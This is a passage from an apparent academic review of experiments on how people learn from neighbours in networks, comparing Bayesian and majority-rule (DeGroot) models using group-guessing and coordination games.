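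If many people follow the majority rule, clans matter outside the laboratory too. Chandrasekhar and colleagues simulated the rule on the real networks of 75 Indian villages, with signals that were right 60% of the time. On average, 20–25% of households got stuck on the wrong answer, and in the worst village over 45% did.

### From three people to forty

In their survey *Networks in the Laboratory*, Choi, Gallo and Kariv (2015) could point to no experiment of this kind with more than seven people on a network. Larger experiments have followed, and the best-fitting model seems to depend on group size. Agranov, Gillen and Persitz (2026) review this work in *Behavioral and Structural Barriers to Information Aggregation in Networks*. A Bayesian model that allows for mistakes fits well with three people, but Choi and colleagues (2023) found that the majority rule fits much better on three networks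 of forty people.

Grimm and Mengel (2020), in *Experiments on Belief Formation in Networks*, placed seven people in a star, circle or kite network and always gave exactly four of them the correct signal. They told some participants only who their own neighbours were, told others how many links people had as well, and showed others the whole network. This information changed the share of correct guesses, although it should make no difference to people who follow the majority rule, since they use only their neighbours' latest guesses.

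Even so, the majority rule matched more individual guesses than the Bayesian model did. Grimm and Mengel report that each model correctly predicted only about 25–30% of the consensus beliefs that groups reached. People gave less weight to neighbours whose information overlapped, though they adjusted more crudely than a Bayesian would. A modified rule that puts more weight on a person's own signal when their neighbours are linked to each other did better than both models, including on two further networks.

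Agranov and colleagues also report how often every member of a group ended with the guess that most signals supported:

| Network | Games in which everyone was right |
|---|---|
| 5 people, all linked (Mueller-Frank and Neri) | 70% |
| 5 people, star (Mueller-Frank and Neri) | 46.5% |
| 7 people, where Bayesians would all be right (Grimm and Mengel) | 27% |
| 18 people, one gatekeeper (Agranov and colleagues) | 12% |
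| 40 people, three networks (Choi and colleagues, 2023) | 0% |

A larger group has more people who can slip, so some of this decline would occur even if each person's guesses were equally good.

### Eighteen people and two habits

Agranov and colleagues ran an experiment with 833 participants from four universities in the United States and Israel. In each session, 18 people played ten games on one of seven networks. Signals were right 70% of the time. Participants could see the network and all their neighbours' past guesses. A game normally ended once nobody had changed a guess for three rounds. Participants earned $20 if their guess in one randomly drawn round was correct and $5 if not.

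Two habits held the groups back. In round two, people tended to keep their own guess when it was in the minority among those they could see, though they should have switched. In round three, many people should have copied a neighbour who was better informed than anyone else they could see, but they tended not to.

| Network of 18 | Minority members who switch in round 2 | People who copy a better-informed neighbour they disagree with, round 3 |
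|---|---|---|
| Everyone linked | 62% | nobody to copy |
| Star | 48% | 46% |
| Small cliques sharing one hub | 54% | 36% |
| Clique of 9, whose gatekeeper alone is linked to 9 outsiders | 35% | 43% of outsiders, 29% of the clique |
| Clique of 9, each linked to one outsider | 58% | 60% |
| Two cliques of 9, one link | 57% | 21% |
| Two cliques of 9, three links | 54% | 25% |

In the fully linked network, anyone could count all the signals after one round. Minority members still ignored the count in almost 40% of cases.

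Reluctance to copy might be reasonable, since the hub may also be sticking to its own signal. Agranov and colleagues checked this for the networks with a single hub, where hubs in the minority failed to switch in about 45% of cases. Copying is still the better choice in nearly every situation. The exception is a clique member in the gatekeeper network when the gatekeeper has not switched and at most one other clique member had guessed the same way as the gatekeeper.

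They then repeated the gatekeeper games with new participants and the same signals, except that the gatekeeper got no signal and everyone knew this. Gatekeepers who began in the minority now switched in 90% of cases instead of 59%. Groups did better without the gatekeeper's signal, with everyone right in 19% of games instead of 12% and most people wrong in 7% instead of 12%. The other participants, especially the outsiders, copied more readily. The new sessions took place online with students from a different university, so the comparison is imperfect, but the effect is large and in the expected direction.

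Copying may also help people for another reason. In *Learning Through Imitation*, Agranov, Lopez-Moctezuma and colleagues gave some participants a public data set and others the same data and a record of other people's past actions. The actions contained no extra information, yet participants who saw them chose the best action more often. Evidently some people read the data better than others, and the rest can benefit by copying them.

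### What a good fit to DeGroot can hide

Much of the majority rule's success comes from cases where it predicts that people will keep their guess. In the 18-person networks, a clique member without outside links should adopt the clique's first majority in round two and never change. Participants did so in 80.8% of 2,312 cases, but the rate was 96.0% among those already in the majority and 50.1% among those who had to change their guess.

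A sharper test uses third-round guesses by people who had behaved as both models predict until then, in 462 cases where both models make a clear prediction:

| Bayesian model | Majority rule | Participants who switched |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | Stay | 1.8% |
| Stay | Switch | 5.1% |
| Switch | Stay | 32.8% |
| Switch | Switch | 42.1% |

These participants responded far more to reasons a Bayesian would recognise than to a local majority, though usually to neither. Agranov and colleagues also tested models of Bayesians who make errors, a majority rule with extra weight on oneself or with weights that change over time, and a mixture of Bayesians and majority followers, but none matched the data. This is evidence against applying the mixture estimated from villagers and students to larger networks.

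Even if DeGroot's rule fit people's guesses perfectly, other rules could fit them equally well. If people treat each guess as a belief of 0.7 in the state guessed and weight everyone equally, the linear, log-linear and harmonic rules all favour the state that most people guessed, so they imply the same next guess. Treating each guess as a private signal, the rule that Mueller-Frank and Neri study, also implies that guess, as long as the two states are equally likely and signals are equally accurate in both. The axioms that separate the linear from the log-linear rule need at least three states, and these experiments have two.

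A good fit supports the weaker claim that many people fail to correct for repeated information. This failure leads to stuck clans, and any of these rules would produce it.

### Agreeing on the right colour

In the guessing games, each person earns money for a correct guess, whatever the others do. Brocas and Carrillo (2025), in *Local Signals, Global Stakes*, instead paid participants only if the whole network chose the true colour at the same moment. They recruited 415 students from a high school in Los Angeles and 265 undergraduates from the University of Southern California, and put them in networks of 10, 15 or 20 people, with the largest size used only for undergraduates.

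In every round, 60% of the group received a correct signal and 40% a wrong one. Participants could change colour as often as they liked for 60 to 90 seconds while watching their neighbours' current choices. If everyone had the true colour selected at the same time, the round ended and each person earned 50 cents. Otherwise nobody earned anything. Each group played 16 rounds, in which the experimenters varied the number of neighbours and either spread the wrong signals evenly or concentrated them in one or two small groups.

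The undergraduates succeeded in 82.3% of rounds in networks of 10 and 69.6% in networks of 15, compared with 26.0% and 21.3% for the high school students. The table compares the conditions the researchers expected to be easiest and hardest.

| Group | Many neighbours, wrong signals spread out | Few neighbours, wrong signals concentrated |
|---|---|---|
| High school, 10 people | 36% | 13% |
| High school, 15 people | 23% | 21% |
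| Undergraduates, 10 people | 87.5% | 62.5% |
| Undergraduates, 15 people | 79% | 68% |
| Undergraduates, 20 people | 45% | 5% |

The differences in the two networks of 15 could easily be due to chance. When Brocas and Carrillo separate the two factors, concentrated wrong signals have a clear harmful effect only on the undergraduates, and having few neighbours has one only on the high school students.

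Groups often got stuck because their clusters were cohesive. In one possible deadlock in a network of 20 people, two clusters of five choose red and the other two choose blue. Sixteen people then see only their own colour, and each of the other four has one neighbour out of three who disagrees, so nobody who follows the local majority would switch.

The undergraduates escaped such deadlocks more often because they kept experimenting. If the round is still running, somebody must be on the wrong colour, so even a person whose neighbours all agree has some reason to doubt them and try the other colour. In networks of 15, participants sometimes broke away from a cluster in which all five members had chosen the same colour. People who could see no neighbour on the other colour made about half of these breaks among the undergraduates and 69% among the high school students. Averaging rules that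 satisfy unanimity forbid leaving a colour that all one's neighbours share, but doing so can be sensible here.

The clock also lets a group succeed without learning the state. The group can agree on red, wait, and switch to blue if nothing happens. In 31 of the undergraduates' 96 rounds in networks of 10, everyone was on the wrong colour at some point and the group then moved off it. Some of their 79 successes may therefore have come more from trial and error than from pooling signals.

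Players in this game lose nothing by trying a colour, so they have no safe action to retreat to. They don't face the doubts about neighbours that stop Bayesian agents from taking a joint risk in the game of Rospuskova and colleagues.

### Conflicting interests and unknown networks

According to Brocas and Carrillo, earlier experiments by Michael Kearns and others showed that people who see only their neighbours can solve hard problems for the whole network, such as colouring it so that no two neighbours match. Kearns, Judd, Tan and Wortman (2009) added a conflict of interest in *Behavioral Experiments on Biased Voting in Networks*. In each of 81 games, 36 people had one minute to agree on one of two colours. They earned money only if the group was unanimous, and some earned more from one colour while the rest earned more from the other. On some networks, the minority who preferred one colour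 held the best-connected positions, and their colour consistently won. In the averaging game of Golub and Jackson, well-connected agents likewise pull the common action towards their own starting point.

In *Experimental Games on Networks*, Charness, Feri, Meléndez-Jiménez and Sutter (2014) studied games with known payoffs, showing some participants the whole network and giving others only partial information about it. When a game had one equilibrium, participants played close to it. When it had several, they tended towards the one with the highest total payoff, but found it harder to coordinate on a demanding equilibrium if they did not know the whole network. In the stag hunt of Wang and colleagues, agents using logit response favour the risk-dominant equilibrium even when another gives everyone a higher payoff. Participants in the laboratory seem to care more about the total payoff than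 those agents do, though the risk of loss still deters them.

### The theory's assumptions in the laboratory

**Truthful reports.** In the 18-person games, 92.2% of first guesses matched the private signal. Brocas and Carrillo's undergraduates first chose the colour of their signal in 91.8% of cases, but the high school students did so in only 63.8%. Most of the mismatches probably came from hesitation or confusion, because participants in these games gain nothing by misleading others. Their behaviour is weak evidence of how competitors such as the stock traders would act, since competitors might have reason to lie.

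A guess does not show how sure a person is, and losing that information can matter more than the choice of averaging rule. Chandrasekhar and colleagues prove that in large networks where nobody has too many links, people who average exact beliefs learn the true state, while people who follow the majority can stay stuck on a wrong answer within tightly linked groups, called clans. Reporting beliefs in a few coarse grades does not remove the problem.

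In some experiments, such as those of Brandts et al. (2015), participants exchange numbers and try to estimate the average of everyone's numerical signals. Corazzini and colleagues (2012) did this with four people, and the final estimates showed the double counting that DeGroot's rule implies. In ordinary conversation, people can also say where they heard something. Mobius, Phan and Szeidl (2015) ran a field experiment whose data were more consistent with people keeping track of sources than with people counting repeated news twice.

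**Fixed weights and imperfect recall.** In the 18-person networks, people with a single neighbour were 11 percentage points more likely to adopt that neighbour's opposing guess if they had seen the neighbour switch between rounds one and two. A switch shows that the neighbour is listening to others. Someone who used only the latest guesses could not react to the switch, so these participants did not have imperfect recall. However, the screen showed the whole history, which makes remembering much easier than in a village or an office.

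Group performance in the 18-person games hardly changed after round three, and 41% of participants never changed their guess after round four. The learning theorems concern agents who receive new signals forever, but participants in all these guessing games get only one signal each. The experiments therefore apply to DeGroot's original setting and can't show whether a steady flow of evidence would eventually correct a clan stuck on a wrong answer.

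None of these experiments tests the process that Huang and colleagues model, in which people learn an unknown state from their own payoffs while adjusting to each other's play. Brocas and Carrillo come closest, because their participants succeed only if everyone agrees on the right colour. But each participant gets a single signal, and during a round they learn nothing about payoffs except that the group has not yet succeeded. Kearns and colleagues and Charness and colleagues study coordination when payoffs are known, while in the guessing games the state is unknown but participants have no reason to match each other.
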